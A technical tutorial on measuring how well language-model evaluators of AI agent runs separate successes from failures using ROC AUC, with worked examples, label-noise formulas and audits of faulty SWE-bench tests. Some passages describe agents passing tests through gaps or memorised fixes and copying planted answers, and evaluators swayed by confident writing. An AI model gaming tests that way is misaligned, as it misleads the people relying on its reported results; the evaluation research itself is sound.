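# Using ROC AUC to check model-graded evaluators against known success and failure

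## What the check is and what ROC AUC counts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through web pages or querying a database, and reading the results until it stops or reaches a limit. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, with the full record of its actions and its final result. An *evaluator* is a language model, with its prompt and its rubric (a list of criteria), that scores a run. Some runs also have a *reference outcome*, which is a pass or fail label that people trust because it comes from tests, an answer key, a check of the state the agent left the system in, or a human verdict.

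ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common way to check an evaluator's scores against reference outcomes for the same set of runs. It is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as one half. An evaluator that always scores the success higher has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

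### Why score a run that already has a label

A pass or fail label is coarse, and on hard tasks nearly every run gets the same one. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan et al., 2026) gave agents raw tissue data and asked them to recover a scientific conclusion from it. A program compared each final answer with the accepted one, and only 47 of 792 runs passed. Four language models also scored the runs against rubrics of the decisions that a sound analysis has to get right. The mean rubric score, roughly the share of criteria met, was above zero for 725 of the 770 runs that all four models had scored. In *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang et al., 2026), a sister benchmark on single-cell data, 125 of 1,068 runs passed and 1,066 had a rubric score above zero. From the labels alone, a developer cannot distinguish an agent that did the analysis well but chose the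 wrong final answer from one that misread the data at the start.

Software tests have the same weakness. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-RM* that a test suite cannot rank two failed attempts at fixing a bug, or two successful ones, and that the tests available for real repositories are often too specific or unrelated to the bug. They trained a model that reads the whole run and returns a number between 0 and 1 without executing anything.

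Evaluators are also useful because many runs have no label. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, explain why this happens with agents that operate graphical interfaces. No rule can decide whether an agent has carried out an instruction to draw a picture, because there are unlimited acceptable pictures. Where a rule is possible, it often depends on a parser for one application and breaks when the application changes, or it contains an answer that goes out of date, such as the name of a company's chief executive. People could judge such runs, but a run can have hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that many projects have turned to language models because human evaluation is expensive. In live use there may be no review at all. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study the "silent failure", in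 which the agent leaves the task unfinished, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply.

An evaluator meant for unlabelled runs can only be tested on labelled ones. The tester hides the labels from the evaluator, collects its scores, and checks whether the successes scored higher than the failures.

### Thresholds, two rates and a curve

The obvious way to look is to pick a *threshold*, treat every run that scores at or above it as a pass, and compare those passes with the reference outcomes. Two shares describe the result:

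- The *true positive rate* is the share of successful runs that score at or above the threshold. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine learning papers call it recall.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that score at or above the threshold.

"Positive" here means a successful run, as it does in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). Papers about monitoring often count a failure as the positive case instead, because monitors are meant to find failures. It helps to check which convention a paper uses before reading its rates.

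An evaluator's results at a single threshold depend on both how well it separates successful runs from failed ones and how lenient it is. Wan and colleagues tested two evaluators built on the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, against human verdicts. Their own system passed 96.4% of the successful runs, while a rival, CUAJudge, passed 62.1%. But only 56.6% of the runs their system passed were real successes, against 72.0% for CUAJudge. These four figures are not enough to tell whether one evaluator separates the runs better, or whether both separate them about equally well and one is more lenient.

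In practice, the threshold may also not have been chosen yet. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) give the example of a medical screening test meant for several clinics, each of which may need its own threshold, so the test has to be assessed before any threshold is chosen. Evaluators of agent runs are often in this position, since the same scores may later be used to filter training data, rank agents or pick out runs for human review.

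The *ROC curve* avoids choosing a threshold by using every one. It plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest. The curve starts at (0, 0), where nothing passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everything does. A good evaluator scores most of the successes above the failures, so its curve climbs steeply and then runs along the top. An evaluator that answers only yes or no produces only one point between the two corners. *AUC* is the area under this curve.

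The name dates from the Second World War. Starting in 1941, radar engineers worked on detecting enemy objects with a receiver. Psychologists soon borrowed the method to study how people perceive faint signals, and doctors adopted it for diagnostic tests. In a diagnostic test, the score might be the level of a protein in the blood, and the reference outcome is whether the patient has the disease. By the time of *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006), ROC graphs were common in medical decision making and spreading in machine learning.

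### Counting pairs

An area on a plot of two rates is hard to picture, but the same number comes out of a simple count. Take a set with *m* successful runs and *n* failed runs. Matching each success with each failure gives *m* × *n* pairs. Let *W* be the number of pairs in which the success scores higher and *T* the number in which the two scores are equal. Then

AUC = (*W* + ½*T*) / (*m* × *n*)

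The half for a tie is what a coin toss would earn on average: if two runs have the same score and someone has to guess which of them succeeded, the guess is right half the time. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, describe AUC in this way for coding agents, as the probability that a truly successful run has a higher predicted chance of success than a truly failing one. (Their predictor works from features of the task and the agent and does not read the run, but the statistic is the same.)

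The top line of the formula, *W* + ½*T*, is a much older quantity, the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. AUC is *U* divided by the number of pairs. This is useful in practice because *U* has a shortcut through ranks. Rank all the runs together from the lowest score to the highest, give tied runs the average of the ranks they occupy, and add up the ranks of the successes. If that sum is *R*, then

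*U* = *R* − *m*(*m* + 1)/2

The subtracted term is the smallest possible rank sum for *m* successes, reached when they fill the bottom *m* places. Subtracting it leaves the number of failures ranked below each success, added up over all the successes.

### Ten runs, worked through

Suppose an evaluator has scored ten runs on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the reference outcome, four runs succeeded, with scores of 90, 80, 70 and 40, and six failed, with scores of 75, 70, 60, 50, 30 and 20. Pairing each success with each failure gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs.

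- The success at 90 scores above all six failures: 6.
- The success at 80 also scores above all six: 6.
- The success at 70 scores above the failures at 60, 50, 30 and 20, ties with the one at 70, and scores below the one at 75: 4.5.
- The success at 40 scores above only the failures at 30 and 20: 2.

The total is 18.5, so the ROC AUC is 18.5 / 24 = 0.771. The shortcut gives the same total. From the lowest score up, the success at 40 has rank 3, the success at 70 shares ranks 6 and 7 with a failure, so its rank is 6.5, and the successes at 80 and 90 have ranks 9 and 10. These ranks add up to 28.5, and subtracting 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 leaves 18.5.

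Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, gives a way to draw the ROC curve without a separate calculation for each threshold. The runs are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, and the curve starts at (0, 0). It moves up by 1/*m* for each success and right by 1/*n* for each failure. Where a success and a failure tie, it makes both moves at once, as a diagonal. For the ten runs, each step up is 1/4 and each step to the right is 1/6.

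| Threshold | Runs that newly pass | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | one success | 1/4 | 0 |
| 80 | one success | 2/4 | 0 |
| 75 | one failure | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 70 | one success, one failure | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 60 | one failure | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 50 | one failure | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| 40 | one success | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 30 | one failure | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 20 | one failure | 4/4 | 6/6 |

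Straight lines join these points. The area under them can be divided into six vertical strips, each 1/6 wide. Each strip corresponds to one of the six failures, the one that moved the curve to the right across that strip. Every strip is a trapezoid (most are rectangles), so its area is 1/6 times the average of its heights at the left and right edges.

| Failure | Height of the curve, left and right | Area of the strip | Successes that score higher |
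|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2/4, 2/4 | 2/24 | 2 |
| 70 | 2/4, 3/4 | 2.5/24 | 2, and 1 tie |
| 60 | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/24 | 3 |
| 50 | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/24 | 3 |
| 30 | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/24 | 4 |
| 20 | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/24 | 4 |

The strips add up to 18.5/24, or 0.771 again. The area equals the pair count because the last two columns match row by row. When the threshold comes down to a given failure, the height of the curve is the share of successes that have already passed the threshold, which are the ones that score higher than that failure. That failure's strip therefore has an area of (successes above it) / (*m* × *n*), and adding the strips adds up the pairs.

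The same argument covers ties. If *a* successes and *b* failures share one score, the curve has a diagonal segment at that score, rising by *a*/*m* over a width of *b*/*n*. The triangle under this segment has area ½ × *ab* / (*m* × *n*), so each of the *ab* tied pairs counts as one half.

### What the values mean

An AUC of 1 means that every success scores above every failure, so some threshold separates the two without error, although the AUC does not show where that threshold lies. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about videos, mixed unmarked synthetic runs with genuine ones to test whether records that merely look plausible could fool an evaluator. The genuine runs averaged 0.758 and the synthetic ones 0.096, and the scores did not overlap, so the AUC was 1.000. But the classes were genuine and synthetic, not success and failure, and telling a fake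 record from a real one may be much easier than telling a real success from a real failure. An AUC applies only to the two classes being compared, so readers need to know what they were.

The ten runs' AUC of 0.771 means that in about 77 of 100 random pairs of one success and one failure, the success scores higher, with each tie counted as half. Rubric scores for real agents in the two biology benchmarks had similar AUCs, 0.77 on single-cell tasks and 0.79 on spatial ones.

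An AUC of 0.5 means that successes score higher than failures as often as they score lower. Random scores give about this value, and an evaluator that gives every run the same score gives exactly this value, because every pair is a tie. Scores with an AUC of 0.5 can still be informative. If half the successes scored 100, the other half scored 0 and every failure scored 50, the AUC would be 0.5, but the scores would identify every success. A sensible rubric is unlikely to produce this pattern, but comparing the score distributions of successes and failures would reveal it.

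An AUC below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes. The first thing to suspect is a sign error, either labels in which 1 stands for failure or scores in which a high number means a bad run. Reversing either the labels or the scores turns an AUC of *x* into 1 − *x*, and reversing both leaves it unchanged. An AUC below 0.5 can also be genuine. Naagarajan and Streif had a language model, Mistral-24B, judge 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. It called 99% of them failures, which made its verdicts almost useless, so they used the probability it gave to its own verdict as the score instead. That score had 642 distinct values, enough for a fair ranking, and its AUC was 0.433. The 64 successes and 596 failures formed 38,144 pairs, and the success scored higher than the failure in about 16,500 of them.

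Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to the task. Success depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off to a human as a run in which the agent gave up. Flipping the score would give an AUC of 0.567, but it would take fresh runs to show that the reversal is real. The 95% interval for the unflipped AUC runs from 0.358 to 0.501, which just includes chance, and the value was below 0.5 for the airline tasks (0.417) but slightly above it for the retail tasks (0.521).

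### What AUC ignores

The pair count uses only the order of the scores. Any change that preserves the order, keeping unequal scores unequal and equal scores equal, therefore leaves AUC exactly as it was. The ten scores could be divided by 100, or squared, or the 90 could become 9,000, and the count would still be 18.5 of 24. (Rounding is not such a change, because it can create ties.)

*SWE-RM* has the model end its reading of a run with YES or NO, and scores the run as the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Using the difference between the two log-probabilities instead would put the scores on a different scale, and many would be negative. But the original score rises whenever that difference rises, so the order of the runs, the ROC curve and the AUC would all stay the same. For the same reason, we can compare the AUC of an evaluator that gives percentages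 with that of one that gives log-odds, without converting either.

An evaluator can be equally harsh on every run without lowering its AUC, but favouring some runs over others can lower it a great deal. Suppose the failures at 60 and 50 came from an agent whose confident writing style earned it 25 extra points each time. They would move up to 85 and 75, the count would fall to 15.5 of 24, and the AUC would drop to 0.646.

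ROC AUC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so an evaluator can have an excellent AUC even if its scores are misleading as probabilities. For example, an evaluator that gives 0.9 to runs that succeed only 60% of the time can still have an excellent AUC. The match between a score and the observed share of successes at that score is called *calibration*, and it has to be measured separately.

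## Choosing the reference outcome and the runs to be scored

An AUC calculation treats every success or failure label as correct. If some labels are wrong, the result mixes the evaluator's errors with the errors in the labels. The result also depends on which runs are in the set, because obvious failures are easier for an evaluator to tell from successes than near misses are. A tester therefore has to choose both the labels and the runs carefully before scoring anything.

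### What each kind of reference shows

Each common source of reference outcomes makes its own kinds of mistake.

| Reference | What a pass shows | How a good run can fail | How a bad run can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code behaves as expected on the inputs in the tests | The tests require a detail that the task never mentioned | The tests leave out part of the task |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | The answer is valid but missing from the key, or worded differently | The agent guesses, remembers or looks up the answer |
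| Final-state check | The system ended in the expected state | The agent reached a different but acceptable state | The agent did damage that the check does not cover |
| Human verdict | A reviewer thought the result met the request | The reviewer misread the work or wanted more than the task asked | The reviewer missed a defect |

Writing an answer key for an open-ended question takes a lot of work. For their spatial biology benchmark, Diks and colleagues took candidate answers from published papers, tried to reproduce each one from the data, had experts attempt the tasks, and read runs from several families of models. They dropped the many published claims that did not reproduce. They still expect the key to exclude some valid conclusions that nobody anticipated. For example, one task is to identify the gene-expression programs that mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to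 its metastases. Collagen deposition is a biologically plausible answer, but the key does not accept it.

A final-state check doesn't test how the agent reached that state. If the right response to a customer's request is to leave the database unchanged, an agent that gives up immediately will pass.

Human verdicts can also be wrong, even when several experts look at the same item. The best-documented case comes from two coding benchmarks.

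### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported issue in one of twelve open-source Python repositories. The tests that check the agent's work come from the project's own fix, and the agent does not see them. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and filtered out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

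Many faults got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails on import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, the original fix behind sympy-18199 dealt with three issues, but the task describes only one.

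OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, which is at least 16% of the 500 tasks in the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken.

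This time, some tests rejected good fixes, and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Insufficient test coverage was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put only 4.1% in that category.

These figures are shares of tasks, but a tester needs the share of wrong labels. Many runs of a broken task can still be labeled correctly. For example, an agent that leaves the bug in place will fail an over-strict test, and failure is the correct label for that run. Someone has to check a sample of runs to find out how many labels are wrong.

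### How label errors shrink AUC

Let *a* be the share of labelled successes that truly failed, and *b* the share of labelled failures that truly succeeded. Suppose a mislabelled run scores like any other run of its true class. Each labelled class is then a mixture of true successes and true failures. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) also starts from this kind of mixture.

Write *A* for the true AUC and draw one labelled success and one labelled failure at random. There are four possibilities. (The last column counts a tie as half a win, as before.)

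| The labelled success truly... | The labelled failure truly... | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled success scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeded | failed | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| succeeded | succeeded | (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |
| failed | failed | *a*(1 − *b*) | ½ |
| failed | succeeded | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

The observed AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. Subtracting ½ from each chance makes the two middle rows zero. The top row becomes *A* − ½ and the bottom row becomes −(*A* − ½), so what remains is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab* times *A* − ½. That factor simplifies to 1 − *a* − *b*, which gives

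observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15, the factor is 0.8. An evaluator with a true AUC of 0.90 will then have a measured AUC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82. A perfect evaluator will have a measured AUC of 0.90, and improving its prompt can't be expected to raise that number.

If *a* + *b* is below 1, errors of this kind shrink the gap in expected AUC between two evaluators scored on the same labels, but do not change which one is higher. A true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.04. Researchers who train classifiers on unreliable labels use the same property. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves that the AUC objective on noisy labels is consistent with the objective on clean labels, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing that the two objectives have the same optimum.

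*a* and *b* depend on the proportion of runs that are good as well as on the test's own error rates. Suppose a test suite rejects 10% of good runs and passes 5% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 runs are good, the suite passes 450 good runs and 25 bad ones, so *a* is 25/475, or about 5%, and *b* is about 10%. A perfect evaluator would have an AUC of 0.93. If only 100 of the 1,000 runs are good, the same suite passes 90 good runs and 45 bad ones, so a third of the labelled successes are false and a perfect evaluator would have an AUC of 0.83. On hard tasks, where few runs succeed, even a slightly lenient test can make a large share of the labelled successes false.

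A tester can estimate *a* and *b* from a hand-checked sample, then invert the formula to estimate the true AUC. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the scores, and often they are not.

### Shared errors and leaks

Observed AUC goes up if the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the reference. At the same error rates as before, 5 of 100 labelled successes actually failed and 15 of 100 labelled failures actually succeeded. An evaluator that gives 1 to every labelled success and 0 to every labelled failure has an observed AUC of 1.00, but its AUC against the true outcomes is only 0.904. A perfect evaluator has an observed AUC of 0.90 on the same labels, so the check would rank it below the worse evaluator.

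The tests and the evaluator are likely to share mistakes on correct but unusual fixes. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had one language model explore each SWE-bench Verified repository and write a weighted checklist for the fix. A second model applied the checklist to code changes submitted by fifteen agent systems. They calculated an AUC within each task, and the average was 0.826. The average was 0.872 for successful changes that resembled the project's own fix and 0.763 for those written differently. The gap could be due to overly specific criteria or to a model having memorised the original fix from its training data. Over-strict tests also favour changes that resemble the project's fix, so the tests and the evaluator could both reject a good fix because it looks different.

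A more direct problem is an evaluator that can see the answer. The run's log might end with test results, for example, or the repository's history might contain the official fix. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used a similar checklist method and reset each repository to its state before the fix. Their evaluator could read the existing tests but not the hidden tests, the official fix or the version history. They also withheld the agent's reasoning, because earlier work had found that seeing it could sway a grader. Gerek and colleagues removed the version history as well, but told the checklist writer how many lines the official fix had changed, so that it could choose a suitable number of criteria. This slightly leaks the answer, and someone using the method on a new task would not have the line count.

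A useful rule is to give the evaluator exactly the information it will have in real use. The record therefore includes the results of any tests the agent ran itself, but not the results of the hidden tests.

Labels can also leak through tuning. If someone adjusts the evaluator's prompt until its scores agree with the labels, its AUC on those runs is a poor guide to its AUC on new ones. Gerek and colleagues tuned their checklist prompt on 85 of the 500 tasks and reported results for the other 415 separately. The average AUC was 0.760 on the tuning tasks and 0.838 on the rest, so overfitting does not explain their overall result.

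Removing leaks from the evaluator's inputs does not remove what its model memorized in training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tasks published after the evaluator's model was trained are the safest test.

### How the mix of runs changes the number

Suppose we add six runs to the ten-run example. In each, the agent crashed at the start, the reference outcome is a fail, and the evaluator's score is 0. There are now 4 successes and 12 failures, which makes 48 pairs. The old pairs still contribute 18.5, and all 24 new pairs are wins, so AUC rises from 0.771 to 42.5/48 = 0.885, even though the evaluator is the same and does no better on the original ten runs.

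If a set has *n* failures and we add *k* more that score below every success, the distance between AUC and 1 is multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *k*). Adding six crashes here halves that distance, from 0.229 to 0.115. Adding 54 instead would give an AUC of 0.977.

Near misses have the opposite effect. On Gerek and colleagues' checklist, failed code changes averaged 0.474 if they passed none of the tests for the requested fix and 0.719 if they passed some. Strong agents produce more near misses. Successful changes scored an average of 0.480 higher than failed ones for the weakest of the fifteen systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. An evaluator that looks good on a weak agent's runs may therefore be much less useful on a strong agent's.

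The runs in the check should come from the same sort of agents and tasks as the runs the evaluator will score later. If a simple program can detect some failures, such as crashes and empty answers, it makes sense to report AUC both with and without those runs. The AUC without them usually matters more, because detecting those failures doesn't require a language model. Combining easy and hard tasks in one set can also raise AUC, and this effect needs a separate analysis.

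### Timeouts, malformed answers and missing scores

Some runs will have no clear outcome or no score. It is best to write the rules for handling them before looking at any results, because each rule can change the AUC and it is tempting to pick one that makes the result look better. The following rules are a reasonable default.

| What happened | Reference outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time or steps | Apply the usual check to what it left behind; if there is nothing to check, fail | Score the run as usual |
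| The agent's answer was malformed | Fail, if the task specified the format | Score the run as usual |
| The test machine or network broke | None; repeat the run, or drop it and report the number dropped | None |
| The evaluator returned no usable score | Keep the label | Try again; if that fails, leave the run out and report a range |
| No trusted outcome exists | None; leave the run out | Not used |

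Published studies differ in how they treat runs with missing or invalid results. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the step where a long run went wrong, keeps every expected run in the total and counts an invalid answer as an error. On the single-cell tasks, Diks and colleagues counted the one run with missing evaluator data as a fail in the pass rate and left it out of the average rubric scores. On the spatial tasks, they calculated AUC only for runs that all four evaluators had scored. Gerek and colleagues had 7,500 possible combinations of task and system. They left 201 out of the AUC because there was no code change or no published test log, and another eight because the code change was too long for the evaluator to read. An agent that submits nothing has failed, though, so another tester might count the empty submissions as failures with a score of 0, which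 could raise AUC in the same way as the crashes did.

Raghavendra and colleagues gave a score of 0 whenever the checklist was missing or invalid. This may be sensible for picking one attempt out of several, but it can distort AUC, because a good run without a valid checklist scores below almost every failure.

One missing score can change the AUC a lot in a small set. In the ten-run example, suppose the evaluator crashes on the success that should have scored 90. Leaving that run out gives an AUC of 12.5/18 = 0.694. Entering 0 gives 12.5/24 = 0.521, and entering a score above all six failures gives 0.771. A tester could report 0.694 with a range from 0.521 to 0.771. With only a few missing scores among thousands of runs, the range will be too narrow to matter, but it still helps to check whether the missing scores come mainly from very long runs, since these may also fail more often.

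### When the score and the label are both right

A low score on a successful run is not always a mistake. The two may measure different things.

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how coding agents reach their results. Its scoring uses no language model, so it is not simply a model grader. Fixed rules label each action as exploring, writing code, checking the work or bookkeeping. A program then compares the run with a map built from other successful runs at the same task, checking which steps the agent covered and whether their order was sensible. On 1,815 runs across 47 tasks, the combined score had an AUC of 0.766 against the test results.

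Their separate quality grade adds 10 points to every run that passed. They calculated AUC from a score without that term, since including it would have made the label part of the score.

Of the 1,136 runs that passed, they classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning the agent reached a working fix through a poor process. In 42 of these, the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked. In 19 the work was short and unchecked, and in 5 the agent explored far too much. For these 66 runs, the label and the low score can both be right. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests, so the label is doubtful. The remaining 15 were valid but unusual solutions, so the low score looks like the mistake. A program sorted the runs into these groups, so the counts are approximate, but they show that a low score on a passing run can have three different causes.

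How an agent succeeded can matter too. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave agents 135 questions under three conditions: with only the information the benchmark intended, with an added source that stated the correct answer, and with an added source that stated a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.0% correctly with no added source, 70.9% with the correct one and 45.0% with the wrong one. Across three models, accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct source than with the wrong one.

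An answer key marks copied and worked-out answers as equally correct. If an evaluator reads the run and marks it down for copying, its AUC may fall even though it was right about the copying. Luo and Peng planted the answers in questions from a single dataset, so their numbers do not show how often this happens in practice. OpenAI gives a natural example, in which the hidden tests for a Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 produced a correct fix, but its memory of the project seems to have helped, since it mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1.

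Luo and Peng's attempt to detect copying also shows how little an AUC can say about a new mix of runs. Their detector looked for a single source that contained the words of both the question and the agent's answer. When one planted source gave the answer, the detector separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC between 0.925 and 0.968. When they split the answer across two sources, the AUC fell to 0.376 for one model and 0.142 for another. (These last figures rest on only 25 and 12 copied answers.)

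A tester who wants an evaluator to judge process or honesty should label a sample of runs for that property and calculate AUC against those labels. Pass or fail is the wrong reference outcome for this purpose, and a modest AUC against it is not a defect in the evaluator.

### Reviewing disagreements by hand

The most useful runs to read are failures with high scores and successes with low ones. Gerek and colleagues selected failures that scored at least as high as the average success, and successes that scored no higher than the average failure. These were 645 of 3,606 failures (17.9%) and 289 of 3,685 successes (7.8%). In the ten-run example, the failures that scored 75 and 70 and the success that scored 40 meet the same criteria.

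Their case studies include errors on both sides:

- In django-16667, the issue reports a crash when a user enters an impossible year. Nine agents fixed the crash in a reasonable way and scored 1.0, but all nine failed, because the tests demand the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.
- In django-14122, a change passed the tests but broke a related feature that they did not cover. It scored 0.083. The evaluator was right about the broken feature, although most of the lost points came from other criteria, some of them too strict.
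- In astropy-8707, a change scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly indented line that stopped the code from loading.
- In django-10914, four agents made effectively the same correct change. Three of them scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

Raghavendra and colleagues examined low scores on successful changes by having GPT-5 classify the criteria that these changes failed in a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5 classified 54% as substantive, such as a missed root cause or edge case, and 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. These classifications are weaker evidence than a review by engineers, but they are a good reason not to assume that either the tests or the evaluator is right.

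Reviewers should form their own view before they see the score or the label. The engineers in the SWE-bench Pro audit similarly judged each task themselves before reading the automated analysis.

Correcting labels only where the evaluator and the reference disagree tends to make the evaluator look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer reads the failure scored 75 in the ten-run example and decides that it was really a success. AUC rises from 0.771 to 0.860. The label on the success scored 90 could also be wrong, and correcting that one instead would lower AUC to 0.595, but nobody would read that run because its score and label agree. To estimate *a* and *b*, or to publish an AUC on corrected labels, the tester should have people review a random sample of all the labelled successes and failures, including those where the evaluator and the reference agree.

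## Turning a grader's output into a score that can be ranked

An evaluator usually outputs text, but calculating AUC requires a number for each run. The several ways to get one differ in cost and in how many runs end up with the same score.

| What the tester uses as the score | Cost per run | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no verdict | One call | 2 |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | One call | 10 |
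| A rubric score with *k* equally weighted criteria, each met or not met | One call, or one per criterion, plus the work of writing the rubric | *k* + 1 |
| A stated confidence from 0 to 100 | One call, or a few extra words if the agent rates its own run | 101 in whole numbers |
| The probability of YES relative to NO | One call to a model that returns token probabilities | Almost as many as there are runs |
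| The average of *n* yes or no verdicts | *n* calls | *n* + 1 |
| The average of *n* ratings from 1 to 10 | *n* calls | 9*n* + 1 |

Most of a call's cost comes from reading the run, so asking for a finer score in the same call adds almost nothing to it. Ten calls cost about ten times as much as one unless the provider discounts repeated input.

The last column gives the maximum number of distinct values, but models often use far fewer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then an integer from 1 to 10. If an evaluator answers 7 or 8 for nearly every run, that scale is hardly finer than a verdict. Similarly, a rubric criterion that every run meets doesn't help rank them.

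Stated confidence must be converted into a probability of success before it can be used to rank runs. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, asked agents to guess whether their own run had succeeded and to give the probability that the guess was right. "Yes" with 0.9 becomes a score of 0.9, and "No" with 0.9 becomes 0.1. Without the conversion, both answers would score 0.9, even though one predicts success and the other predicts failure.

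### Ties and coarse scales

The ten-run example shows how a coarse scale affects AUC. The full scores gave 18 wins, 1 tie and 5 losses among the 24 pairs. The table shows what would happen if the evaluator gave only a pass or fail verdict, with runs passing at or above a cutoff of 60, 70 or 80. It also includes a five-point scale that divides 0 to 100 into equal bands (up to 20, 21 to 40, and so on).

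| Score | Wins | Ties | Losses | AUC | If ties count as losses | If ties count as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 18 | 1 | 5 | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.792 |
| Five-point scale | 15 | 5 | 4 | 0.729 | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Pass at 60 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Pass at 70 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.708 | 0.500 | 0.917 |
| Pass at 80 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

A coarse scale turns some wins and some losses into ties. AUC falls if more of these ties were wins than losses, as one would expect with a useful evaluator. Both the number and the position of the boundaries matter. Here the verdict at 80 has a higher AUC than the five-point scale because the five-point scale puts two successes in the same band as the two highest-scoring failures.

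For a verdict, AUC reduces to a simple formula. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A success beats a failure only if the success passes and the failure does not, which happens in a share TPR × (1 − FPR) of the pairs. The two tie if both pass or neither does, which happens in a share TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Adding the wins to half the ties gives

AUC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

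The AUC of a pass/fail verdict equals its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes that pass and the share of failures that do not. At a threshold of 70, TPR is 3/4 and FPR is 2/6, so AUC and balanced accuracy are both 0.708. The ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at the evaluator's one real point. The rest of each line is interpolated, and a tester could reach those points only by overriding some verdicts at random.

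Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result and shows how much it depends on the half point for ties. If ties count as losses, the AUC of a verdict is TPR × (1 − FPR). In his example, 50 of 85 positive cases and 32 of 84 negative cases test positive, which gives 0.604 with the half point and 0.364 without it. In Stata, the `roctab` command returned 0.604 and the `rocreg` command returned 0.364. Python's scikit-learn, SAS and the R packages he tried all returned 0.604.

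Muschelli prefers to give ties no credit when a score is naturally discrete, and he asks authors to state which rule they used. Giving ties half a point has a clear advantage for checking evaluators because it keeps chance at 0.5. Without it, an evaluator that tosses a coin for each verdict would have an AUC of about 0.25, and one that passes every run would have an AUC of 0.

### Comparing a verdict with a graded score

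In the ten-run example, the same evaluator has an AUC of 0.771 with its full scores and 0.708 with its scores cut at 70. If a report listed these results as two evaluators without stating the format, the one with full scores would appear to have better judgment.

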